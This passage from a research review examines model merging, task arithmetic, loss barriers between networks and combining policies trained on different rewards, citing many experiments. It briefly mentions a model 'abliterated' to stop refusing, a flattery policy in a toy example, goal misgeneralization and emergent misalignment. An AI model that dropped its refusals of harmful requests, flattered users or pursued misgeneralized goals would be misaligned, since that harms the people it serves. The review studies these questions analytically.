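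However, overlap can also help. Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, measured how much of each task's accuracy gain from fine-tuning survived when CLIP models were merged by plain task arithmetic. The surviving gain had no clear correlation with the cosine between the task's vector and the merged one, but it had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of the task's weight change that lay within the main directions of the merged matrix. That share ranged from 0.75 to 0.87.

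The tasks that did best belonged to groups of similar tasks, such as the two sets of satellite images, or MNIST, house numbers and traffic signs. Task vectors within a group point in similar directions, so they reinforce each other when added. Car models, textures and SUN397's scenes had no similar tasks to reinforce them and gained least. Cars and scenes were also the two tasks that fell below the base model in Damirchi and colleagues' results.

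The two findings are compatible if a shared direction helps tasks that require the same change along it and harms tasks that require different changes, much as in Li and colleagues' aligned and contradictory cases. However, the correlation is based on only eight tasks, and similar tasks might survive merging better for other reasons.

Marczak and colleagues used the result to design Iso-C, which gives every component of the merged matrix the same strength so that a few common directions no longer outweigh the rest. Iso-C improved the merged CLIP models considerably but worked much less well on a more varied collection of language models.

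### Merging whatever is available

In most merging experiments, researchers deliberately choose distinct tasks. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) instead used fine-tuned models that other people had shared online. The study covered two base models from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each with three to eight billion weights. For each base model, it used 12 fine-tuned versions, trained for purposes as varied as mathematics, Italian, finance and controlling a smart home.

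They merged random subsets of two to ten versions, and all 12 together, then tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Besides task arithmetic, TIES and Iso-C, they tried Model Stock, which moves only part of the way from the base model to the average of the fine-tuned ones, and TSV-Merge, which keeps each task's strongest components and makes them orthogonal across tasks. They also tried Subspace Boosting, which is used with other methods to strengthen the weaker components of the merged change.

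| Method | Change from base, two models merged (points) | Change from base, 12 merged (points) | Distance from base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 | generally below 50 |
| Task arithmetic with boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 | generally below 50 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 | generally below 50 |
| TIES with boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 | generally below 50 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 | generally below 50 |
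| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 | about 100 to over 300 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 | about 100 to over 300 |

The accuracy figures are averages over the four base models. Plain task arithmetic, the oldest method, improved steadily as Hitit and colleagues added fine-tuned models, and every merge of six or more beat the base model. The average fine-tuned version was about a point worse than its base, so the gain did not come from a few strong versions. The merge of all 12 beat the best single version by 0.8 points on the smaller Llama but fell 0.6 points short of it on the larger one. The comparison for the Qwen models is unclear, because the best version scores below the base model in one table, while a quarter to a third of the versions score above it in another.

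The software divides the sum of the task vectors by their number, so what the paper calls task arithmetic is an average. The average of 12 nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 0.29 times as long as one of them, while their sum is 3.5 times as long. Adding the average changes the base model so little that accuracy barely changed when the scaling coefficient varied from 0.1 to 1.9, although it fell sharply at 10. When Hitit and colleagues used the sum instead, accuracy fell rapidly as they raised the coefficient, even within the usual range.

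TIES had a similar problem. Its accuracy in these experiments fell steadily as the coefficient rose, and Hitit and colleagues settled on a coefficient of only 0.1. They suspect that trimming and voting remove small and opposing changes that would otherwise cancel, which makes the merged vector longer. If so, the steps meant to reduce interference can move the merged model further from the base when the models being combined are a mixed collection.

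Distance from the base model doesn't fully explain the failures. Task arithmetic with boosting stayed about as close to the base as the other successful methods, but lost 4.5 points on average when it merged just two models. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also ran with a coefficient of 1, and a smaller one would have kept them closer to the base, so their losses aren't evidence that they chose the wrong directions.

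An average improvement of one point is also weak evidence that the merged model contains 12 sets of skills. The benchmarks measure general ability, and few test what the individual versions were for. The pool for the smaller Llama included one version fine-tuned for safety and another labelled "abliterated", a common name for models edited to stop refusing requests. These two versions conflict on the same inputs, but none of the 16 benchmarks measured refusals, so the study can't show which tendency prevailed.

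Hitit and colleagues also ran a more structured test, using three mathematics models and three medical ones for each Qwen base. A merge of all six did about as well on mathematics and medicine as merges of three from a single field. They conclude that the problems in the main experiment came from combining models with no clear division of roles. They may be right, but averaging six vectors also reduces each one to a sixth of its original strength, and interference is hard to detect in a model that has barely moved from its base.

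### When particular tasks collapse

Some tasks fail far more severely than an average over 16 benchmarks would suggest. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families separately on eight tasks from GLUE, an older set of language tests. They then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each base model. The following table shows the results of task arithmetic on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The last column gives the difficulty score, their predictor of collapse, which is explained below.

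| Task | Specialist (%) | Merged (%) | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 95.4 | 93.6 | 1.72 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 82.7 | 81.2 | 1.56 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 88.4 | 86.2 | 1.47 |
| RTE (same question, other texts) | 90.3 | 85.6 | 1.73 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 92.6 | 85.1 | 1.68 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 89.5 | 75.5 | 1.78 |
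| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 84.2 | 62.6 | 2.51 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 73.2 | 38.0 | 4.89 |

Merging hurt performance most on WNLI, QQP and MRPC, and the larger Qwen models showed much the same pattern. MRPC and QQP both involve identifying paraphrases, so including a similar task in the merge didn't prevent the drop.

The 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on WNLI fell from 84.5% to 11.3%. These percentages match a test of 71 questions, so the number of right answers dropped from 60 to 8. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. Either the merged model gave replies that the scoring didn't accept, or the other tasks' vectors systematically reversed its answers, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with contradictory colours.

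Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA models based on Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its specialist's performance, and only one group kept every task's loss within 10%. They found a highly significant effect of task identity on the loss but detected no effect of merging method. Theest second result needs some caution because DARE, a method that deletes random entries of each vector and enlarges the rest, lost 66% on average on the larger Llama, while plain averaging lost 22%.

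To find out what predicts collapse, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the GLUE specialists for the smallest Qwen model. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weights, including cosine similarity and the share of weights with opposite signs. None correlated significantly with the loss under any merging method. They then ran the specialists on the same examples, five from each task, and measured how far apart their hidden states were at the last layer. This distance correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE.

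A task's difficulty score is high if its specialist's hidden states are far from those of the other seven. WNLI and QQP stand out on this score, but MRPC does not, even though it lost about three times as much accuracy as RTE, which scored only slightly lower. Each correlation in the larger merges is also based on only eight tasks, so one extreme case such as WNLI can strongly influence it. In one of the Mistral groups, replacing the task with the highest difficulty score reduced the largest loss from 71% to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement. This suggests the score could help in choosing what to merge, though removing the task that had collapsed was bound to help.

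The theoretical explanation is geometric. On a given input, each specialist's hidden state is a point in space, and the merged model has to produce a single point. If two specialists are a distance Δ apart, the merged point must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. Its squared error is therefore at least Δ²/4, however clever the merging method. The paper also argues that some weighted average of the models keeps the worst squared error within

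Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. This is close to Δ²/2 for a large model. If Δ is 4, for example, the error can't be below 4 and need not exceed about 8. The paper's introduction presents the second formula as a minimum, but the theorem gives it as a level that merging can achieve. The proof of that part also assumes that hidden states change linearly with the weights, which is at best roughly true.

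The lower limit is sound, but it doesn't make collapse inevitable. It concerns the specialists' hidden states on the same inputs, whereas a merged model only has to match the WNLI specialist on WNLI questions and the QQP specialist on QQP questions. A weight-disentangled network could do both, however much the two specialists differed on each other's inputs. Jointly trained models also have only one hidden state per input, and in the TIES experiments they came close to the specialists' performance on every architecture. The limit would matter more for two goals that apply to the same inputs, like honesty and flattery in the earlier example.

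### Collision, distance or dilution?

The failures could mean that fine-tuning creates separate components that sometimes collide, or that vectors combine only while they stay small. The in-the-wild results mostly favour the second explanation, since the largest drops in performance from merging many models came when the weights moved furthest from the base. We would expect this from a standard limit, given by Song and Zheng, on how much averaging two fine-tuned models can raise their average loss. The limit grows with the square of the distance between the models, as does the limit on the error in cross-task linearity.

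Merging collapse is harder to explain by distance alone. All eight tasks share one merged model, at one distance from the base, yet performance collapses on WNLI and holds up on film reviews. The combination of tasks clearly matters, but this doesn't require components, because task vectors can also interfere with each other in the earlier two-weight model, which has none.

Collision may also explain less of these results than the word "collapse" suggests. Averaging eight vectors gives the merged model only an eighth of each. A task that the base model already does well can survive this, but a task that depends heavily on its own vector may fail because an eighth is too little. Adding an eighth of the WNLI vector alone to the base model would separate the two explanations. If that model also scored about 38%, the other seven vectors would have done no harm, whereas a much higher score would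 show that they caused the failure. Cao and colleagues measured losses only against specialists with their full vectors, so their figures combine the effects of dilution and collision.

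## Can networks that learned different rules for the same task be combined?

Networks that follow different rules can sometimes be combined without losing accuracy on the task they share, but in several experiments, models interpolated between the two networks' weights did worse than either network. This case resembles goal misgeneralization more closely than merging models trained on unrelated tasks does. In CoinRun, an agent that pursued the coin and one that pursued the right-hand end would behave alike in nearly every training level, and would differ only when the coin was placed elsewhere. Merging a model trained on film reviews with one trained on pronoun questions reveals little about whether a network's rule is separate from its skills, because the two tasks have different inputs and answers.

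### The line between two models

Suppose two networks, A and B, come from the same base. The models on the straight line between them have the weights

αθA + (1 − α)θB = θ0 + ατA + (1 − α)τB

where α runs from 0 to 1. Interpolation is therefore task arithmetic with two scaling coefficients that add up to 1. The networks have linear connectivity if every model on the line performs about as well as the two ends. The loss barrier measures how far they fall short of this:

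barrier = largest value, over all α, of L(αθA + (1 − α)θB) − [αL(θA) + (1 − α)L(θB)]

If the ends have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. *BUMP* (2026) similarly defines an accuracy barrier from the lowest accuracy on the line.

A toy example can show how a barrier arises between two rules. The input has two cues, x1 and x2. In training, both cues are 1 and the right output is 1, so either cue is enough to predict the output. Network A uses only x1, and network B uses only x2. The test input is (1, −1), where the cues disagree.

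In a one-stage design, the output is a·x1 + c·x2. Network A has weights (a, c) = (1, 0), and network B has (0, 1). In a two-stage design, each cue passes through two weights, so the output is a·b·x1 + c·d·x2. Network A then has weights (a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 0, 0), and network B has (0, 0, 1, 1).

| Share of A (α) | One-stage output in training | Two-stage output in training | Two-stage squared error | Output when cues disagree (both designs) |
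|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.14 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The one-stage network shifts gradually from one rule to the other and stays correct on the training input throughout. The two-stage network has a barrier of 0.25.

This suggests an argument against separable rules. If a rule were an additive component, A would be some shared skills plus one component, and B would be the same skills plus another. Moving along the line from A to B would gradually replace one component with the other. Both rules give the right answer on the training data, so every mixture should too, and there should be no barrier. If there is a barrier, the rule isn't an additive component.

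### Text classifiers that use word overlap or syntax

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for such barriers in BERT, an early Google language model, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They studied 100 copies fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same base and training data and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of a new output layer.

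The researchers tested which rule each copy had learned using HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the doctor", though both sentences use the same words. The right answer to every pair they used was "no", so a model that judged only by word overlap would always answer "yes" and score 0%.

The researchers first took the five best and five worst copies on this test and interpolated between their weights. Copies within each group were well connected, but between the groups, the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose along the line and accuracy fell. The loss on HANS had no matching peak, much as the two-stage toy network's output changes smoothly when the cues disagree.

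They then measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of copies, and sorted the copies into two clusters. They did the same for 100 copies trained on QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 trained on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The diagnostic test for QQP used questions with rearranged words, and the one for CoLA used sentences from linguistics papers outside the training set. The scores below are accuracy for MNLI, F1 for QQP and a correlation coefficient for CoLA, all multiplied by 100.

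| Task | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger cluster | Diagnostic test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | 60.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 57.6 |

MNLI is the clearest case. The clusters differ by half a point on the ordinary test and by 20 points on HANS, where all 12 copies in the smaller cluster scored well below the larger cluster's average. But the larger cluster still got 70% of these pairs wrong. It also had its own shortcut of accepting any sentence that appears as a grammatical unit inside the other. Under that rule, "the train is late" would follow from "if the train is late, we will wait". The clusters therefore differ in whether their shortcut uses syntax. The smaller cluster may have failed to learn syntax, which would be a difference in capability rather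 than in anything like a goal.

The other two tasks are weaker evidence. On QQP, the clusters differ by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic test. The ordinary test separates them more cleanly relative to the spread within each cluster, so the barriers might divide better models from worse ones. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single copy, which happened to generalize best.

More training on the same data would not reliably correct the rule learned by copies in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues compared the clusters at several stages of fine-tuning on QQP. Copies near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, but those deep inside the smaller one moved further into it.

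These barriers may have causes other than the rules. Clusters also appeared when the copies were compared by the straight-line distance between their weights, and this distance strongly predicted HANS accuracy. Averaging can raise the loss more when two models are further apart, so distance alone might explain the high barriers. Juneja and colleagues found that a given rise in the barrier went with a larger increase in distance within clusters than between them, which suggests that distance isn't the only cause. But training the new output layer before the rest of the network greatly reduced the barriers and mostly removed the clusters, while HANS scores changed only slightly.

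Mismatched units are a less likely cause. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of units that would align the copies better and found that the copies were already aligned. However, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers have symmetries other than reordering, and that accounting for these can reduce or remove a barrier.

### Image classifiers with a planted cue

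In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) had more control over the rules because they added one themselves. They put a small box on pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the box's position indicated the category. A network could then classify a picture by its content or by the box. They also ran experiments with coloured boxes on CIFAR-100 and with Dominoes, a dataset that joins each photograph to a picture of clothing from a matching category.

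They define two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. To test this, they moved the box at random, or kept the box and replaced the picture. A network that relies on the box fails when the box moves, but still gives the answer the box indicates when the picture changes.

Networks trained with and without the box had barriers on the straight line between them, even after their units were reordered. But these networks started from different random weights, and according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity typically requires either shared early training or alignment of the units. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained with the box and fine-tuned them on pictures without it. These experiments are more relevant to task vectors because the networks at both ends of the line share a training history.

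At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. If the box had predicted the category perfectly in the original training, a barrier appeared even at small rates. In that case, the original network had learned nothing useful about the pictures, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

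From this, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight path connects two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, the networks use different mechanisms. The argument against additive rules depends on the converse, that different mechanisms produce a barrier. Lubana and colleagues don't claim this in general, and they note that one can interpolate between any two solutions of a linear system, whatever their mechanisms, as in the one-stage toy network.

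Their formal result, however, covers only a restricted form of the converse. For a simple network with one hidden layer, they argue that two solutions can't be linearly connected if they rely on cues of different complexity, meaning that one cue needs a more intricate decision boundary than the other. Cues of equal complexity might still allow a straight path, although they consider this unlikely in practice. In CoinRun, "move right" is arguably a much simpler rule than "find the coin", so if the result carried over to such agents, we would expect a barrier between agents that learned different rules.

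Lubana and colleagues also used barriers to change a network's rule. Their method fine-tunes the network on a small set of clean pictures. At the same time, it raises the loss on pictures with the box at points between the old weights and the new ones. A further penalty makes the network's internal features similar with and without the box. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks originally trained with the box in 60% of pictures.

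| Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean pictures | No box (%) | Correct box (%) | Box moved at random (%) | Box kept, picture replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| With a barrier | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could correctly classify three quarters of the pictures when there was no box, but it still followed the box when there was one. This is closer to CoinRun than the BERT results are, because the network could classify the pictures but relied on the box instead. With a barrier, accuracy was about the same wherever the box was, and fell to chance when the picture was replaced. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 42.7% without a box, 65.0% with the correct box and 36.4% with a random one.

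A task vector from the ordinary fine-tuning runs would capture little of the intended rule change. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors combine best when fine-tuning uses a low learning rate, but in these experiments low rates usually left the old rule in place. Vectors that combine well may therefore often be too small to replace a rule. This inference comes from small image networks, and a large pre-trained model might need a much smaller change to switch rules.

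### Different rules without a barrier

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) found networks that had learned different rules but were still connected by a flat path. They fine-tuned copies of BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews and planted a different shortcut in each copy's training data. In one, the order of two special tokens indicated the label. In another, the label depended on which of the two appeared together with a third token. Every copy also trained on ordinary reviews, so it learned to judge sentiment too.

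Interpolating between two such copies kept accuracy on ordinary reviews steady and sometimes raised it above that of either copy, but both shortcuts had disappeared by the midpoint. Averaging six copies produced a model that followed almost none of the six shortcuts and did significantly better on ordinary reviews than the individual copies. A shortcut that two copies shared mostly survived averaging.

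So different rules don't always produce a barrier. This is a mild case, because all the copies shared a skill that was enough for the ordinary reviews, and that could keep accuracy up while the shortcuts faded. The model in the middle also didn't use a little of each shortcut. In the two-stage toy network, halving both weights on a path cuts the path's effect to a quarter, and something similar could explain why the shortcuts vanished so quickly.

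Zaman and colleagues also estimated which weights mattered most for each behaviour. Knowledge that the copies shared tended to depend on similar weights, while the shortcuts they didn't share depended on distinct sets. This is some evidence that the shortcuts were partly separate from the main skill. It doesn't show that anyone could move a shortcut intact into another network, and averaging didn't achieve this.

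### What a barrier rules out

A barrier is evidence that a rule does not add linearly to the network's output, but the rule can still be a separate component. In the two-stage toy network, the weights a and b serve only one rule, and c and d serve only the other. Deleting either pair would leave the other intact, yet there is still a barrier because each rule's strength is the product of its two weights. Mixing the two networks equally halves both weights, which leaves each rule with only a quarter of its effect.

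The barrier also depends on the coefficients adding up to 1. If the toy network's base weights are all zero, its task vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Scaling both by 0.71 instead of 0.5 before adding them gives an output of about 1 on the training input. Task arithmetic allows this because its coefficients don't have to add up to 1, as they do in interpolation. A failed interpolation therefore doesn't show that every combination of the two vectors would fail.

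A curved path can also avoid the barrier. If the toy network's weights follow a = b = √α and c = d = √(1 − α), the training output is exactly 1 throughout. Lubana and colleagues found simple curved paths between their cue-reliant and cue-free networks. They also use earlier theory to show that some continuous path around the barrier must exist if the network is slightly larger than it needs to be. That theory holds whatever rules the networks use, so a curved path is not evidence that rules are components.

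A curved path also does not necessarily replace one rule with another step by step. Juneja and colleagues found a path between two copies of BERT, one of which relied more on word overlap than the other. The loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant along the path, but the loss on HANS had peaks. Measuring only the loss on ordinary examples would therefore have missed the models along the path that had a worse rule.

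Training can apparently move between rules without a visible loss of performance. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports language-model training runs that oscillated between competing grammatical rules while their training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed stable. Other runs settled on one rule. But a low loss barrier may not be enough for training to move between solutions. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found that the curvature of the loss can still rise along straight paths where the loss barrier has disappeared, and argues that this helps confine training to one region.

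### Larger and more recent models

Longer pre-training seems to weaken the link between barriers and rules without removing the barriers. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pre-training. The fine-tuned RoBERTa copies did much better on HANS than the BERT copies and no longer formed clear clusters, but the barriers between them were about as large. This is another reason not to treat a barrier between two copies as a sign that they learned different rules.

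Direct replications in large language models are hard to find, but the split between rules also appears outside BERT. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. All were perfect on the kind of sentence they had trained on, where moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary give the same result. On sentences where the two rules give different results, the models fell into two distinct groups.

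*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters, small sets of added weights, trained on the same task in English and in another language. The two adapters were linearly connected when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another or answering questions, but not when it was mathematics. On the connected tasks, the English adapter already worked in the other language. The result shows that connectivity varies by task in newer models, but it can't isolate the effect of learning different rules because the adapters also had different training data.

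Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly, comes closer to a difference in goals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether the same narrow data could lead to a different solution. They found no strong run that matched the training loss and was better aligned on broader questions. If such a solution exists, these schedules didn't reach it, so they had no second set of weights with which to test for a barrier.

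## Do weights trained on different rewards combine as the rewards do?

Weights trained on different rewards combine only approximately as the rewards do, and sometimes not at all. In theory, mixing two rewards is the same as mixing the log-probabilities of the two models trained on them. Averaging the models' weights gives the same result only if the log-probabilities change linearly with the weights. In experiments, varying the proportions of the average often trades one reward smoothly against another, but some merges of models trained by reinforcement learning score below their base model.

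Rewards are a better test case for separable goals than the datasets in most merging experiments, because developers choose a reward to express what they want a model to pursue.

### Why rewards add in log-probabilities

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response, or an agent takes each possible action. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Training then tries to maximize

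average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model's policy and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a reward r, the best possible policy is

π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where y is a response, and ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy π falls short of this one by β × KL(π ‖ π_r), which is zero only if the two policies are identical.

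Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of a response is its log-probability under the reference model, plus r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every response. Suppose π1 and π2 are the best policies for rewards r1 and r2, with the same reference model and the same β. The best policy for the mixed reward α1r1 + α2r2 then satisfies

log(π_mix/π_ref) = α1 log(π1/π_ref) + α2 log(π2/π_ref) + constant

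*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) calls each of these logarithms a log-ratio. If α1 and α2 add up to 1, the reference model cancels out, and the mixed policy is a weighted geometric mean of the other two.

For example, suppose one policy gives two responses the probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and another gives them (0.4, 0.6). With equal weights, the geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566 and √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346, which rescale to (0.62, 0.38). This is close to the plain average, (0.6, 0.4). The two results differ much more when a compromise is available, as in the following invented case, based on the earlier example of a weak poem.

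| Response | Honesty policy | Flattery policy | Plain average | Best policy for the mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.18 |
| Tactful criticism | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| False praise | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.355 | 0.18 |

A user who picked one of the two models at random for each poem would get the plain average. The mixed reward favours responses that both policies are reasonably likely to produce.

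These results concern probabilities, and averaging weights gives the same mixture only if the log-ratios are linear in the weights, which is at best roughly true of fine-tuned networks. Suppose a toy network multiplies two weights to get the logarithm of the odds between two responses. Its base weights, (1.5, 0), give even odds. Training moves one copy to (2, 0.693) and another to (1, −0.405), producing the policies (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The average of their weights, (1.5, 0.144), gives the first response a probability of 0.55, whereas training on the mixed reward would give 0.62.

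### Combining the outputs of trained models

Real training rarely reaches the best possible policy, so Hamidieh and colleagues tested how closely it follows the formula. They trained LoRA copies of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model on one reward each, combined the copies' log-probabilities at every token, and compared the result with a model trained directly on the mixed reward. Twenty of the rewards were simple measures of a text, such as readability, formality or variety of vocabulary, and others came from reward models.

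The table shows the combined policy's distance from the directly trained policy, divided by the reference model's distance from that policy. A value below 1 means the combined policy was closer to the directly trained policy than the reference model was.

| Source of the combined copies | Median relative distance | Mixtures closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Text measures, reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
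| Text measures, offline training | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| Four general reward models | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The offline copies learned from fixed pairs of responses ranked by the reward. Their combination achieved much of the directly trained model's gain in reward but didn't reproduce its behaviour. Two models can evidently get similar rewards and behave differently, so similar rewards are weak evidence that they have the same goal.

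Hamidieh and colleagues mixed a reward for correct mathematics answers with one for short responses, in three proportions. The combined policy came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length, while the best single copy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. But after reinforcement learning on text measures, a single copy recovered the reward on mixtures of those measures about as well as the combination did, partly because some of the mixtures gave one reward most of the weight.

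Combining many copies also required a correction for strength. The average of unrelated log-ratios is shorter than any one of them, much like the average of 12 nearly orthogonal task vectors. But a model trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the reference model as any single copy does, because the training methods used for the text measures discard the scale of the reward. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore scaled the combination up, by a factor of √k for k unrelated copies with equal weights.

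They also measured how many independent directions the 20 copies used. The weight changes were nearly orthogonal and used almost as many directions as there were copies, but the log-ratios used only about half as many directions as the rewards did. For ten copies trained on different reward models, the log-ratios of nine copies explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth copy's log-ratios. The rewards for those nine explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth copy's reward.

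Changes that look separate in the weights can therefore have strongly overlapping effects on behaviour. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the reference model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify, or that different rewards may share useful behaviours. Either possibility counts against treating nearly orthogonal task vectors as separate goals.

The overlap also makes it possible to predict the effect of a new reward that isn't a mixture of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues first checked how much of the new reward's variation the existing log-ratios could explain. Some predictions recovered less than half of the reward gain and were also no closer to the trained model than the reference model was. This happened with 3 of the 23 predictions that passed the check and 15 of the 27 that didn't. The check can miss a rare response that exploits the reward, and the experiments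 didn't test whether the method predicts unintended effects of training.

### Interpolating the weights instead

Combining outputs requires running every copy. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, ran an early large test of the cheaper alternative, which is to fine-tune one copy per reward and interpolate the weights. They stated two working hypotheses:

- Every reward is at least as high for an interpolated model as the weighted average of that reward at the ends of the line. This is the condition for having no barrier, applied to each reward separately.
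- The interpolated models make up the Pareto front, meaning that no other model from the same training procedure could improve one reward without lowering another.

If the second hypothesis holds, the best model for any weighted mix of the rewards lies somewhere on the line, so users can pick their own trade-off without further training. The usual alternative is to train a new model for every mix.

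The main language experiments fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with LoRA. The tasks were summarizing news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. For news summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. In every case, the interpolated models scored above the straight line between the scores of the two fine-tuned models, as the first hypothesis requires.

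The interpolated models also lay close to the models trained on mixed rewards. Rame and colleagues compared the two sets by the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Interpolation was slightly worse for news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better for Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). The two methods tied at 0.140 in an image-captioning experiment that used two measures of overlap with human-written captions.

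In image generation, interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned copies did better than training on the mixed reward. One copy was trained with a reward model that scored general aesthetic quality, and the other with a reward model that had learned from a mix of real-life and manga images. Interpolations that gave the second copy 10% or 20% of the weight even scored higher on the first copy's reward than the first copy did.

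These results are good evidence that interpolation can produce useful trade-offs, but many of the rewards didn't represent very different goals. For most of the language tasks, both reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in architecture and training. Two copies of a model trained on such similar rewards should be easy to combine.

The rewards conflicted more clearly in an experiment on locating objects in pictures, where training for small objects made the model worse at finding large ones. Averaging the weights of copies trained for small, medium and large objects only returned performance to about its level before this training. Training on all three rewards together did no better.

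Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting where each reward is a quadratic function of the weights. An example shows how the first can hold while the second fails. Suppose two rewards depend on two weights, x and y:

R1 = −4(x − 1)² − y²

R2 = −x² − 4(y − 1)²

R1 depends mostly on the weight x, and R2 mostly on the weight y. Starting from base weights (x, y) = (0, 0), training on R1 ends at (1, 0) and training on R2 ends at (0, 1).

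| Weights | R1 | R2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, (0, 0) | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Trained on R1, (1, 0) | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Trained on R2, (0, 1) | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Interpolated halfway, (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Trained on the average, (0.8, 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Both vectors added in full, (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The model halfway between the two fine-tuned models scores much higher than their average score on each reward, so there is no barrier between them. But training on the mixed reward finds a better model that isn't on the line between the two. Adding the two task vectors in full also beats interpolation, because halving each vector weakens a change that hardly lowers the other reward. If the two rewards were equally sensitive to each weight, the halfway model would be the best.

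### Control policies

Control tasks are a natural place to look for conflicts between objectives, since speed usually costs energy. Rame and colleagues cite earlier work that averaged decision transformers, networks that choose actions by treating control as sequence prediction. In their own experiment, simulated humanoids learned to walk with the reward

R = velocity − α × (sum of squared actions)

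One copy was trained with α = 0 and took risks, while the other was trained with α = 1 and was more cautious. Interpolated models again scored above the straight line between the two copies' scores. But a humanoid trained on the average of the two rewards (α = 0.5) did slightly better than any interpolated model.

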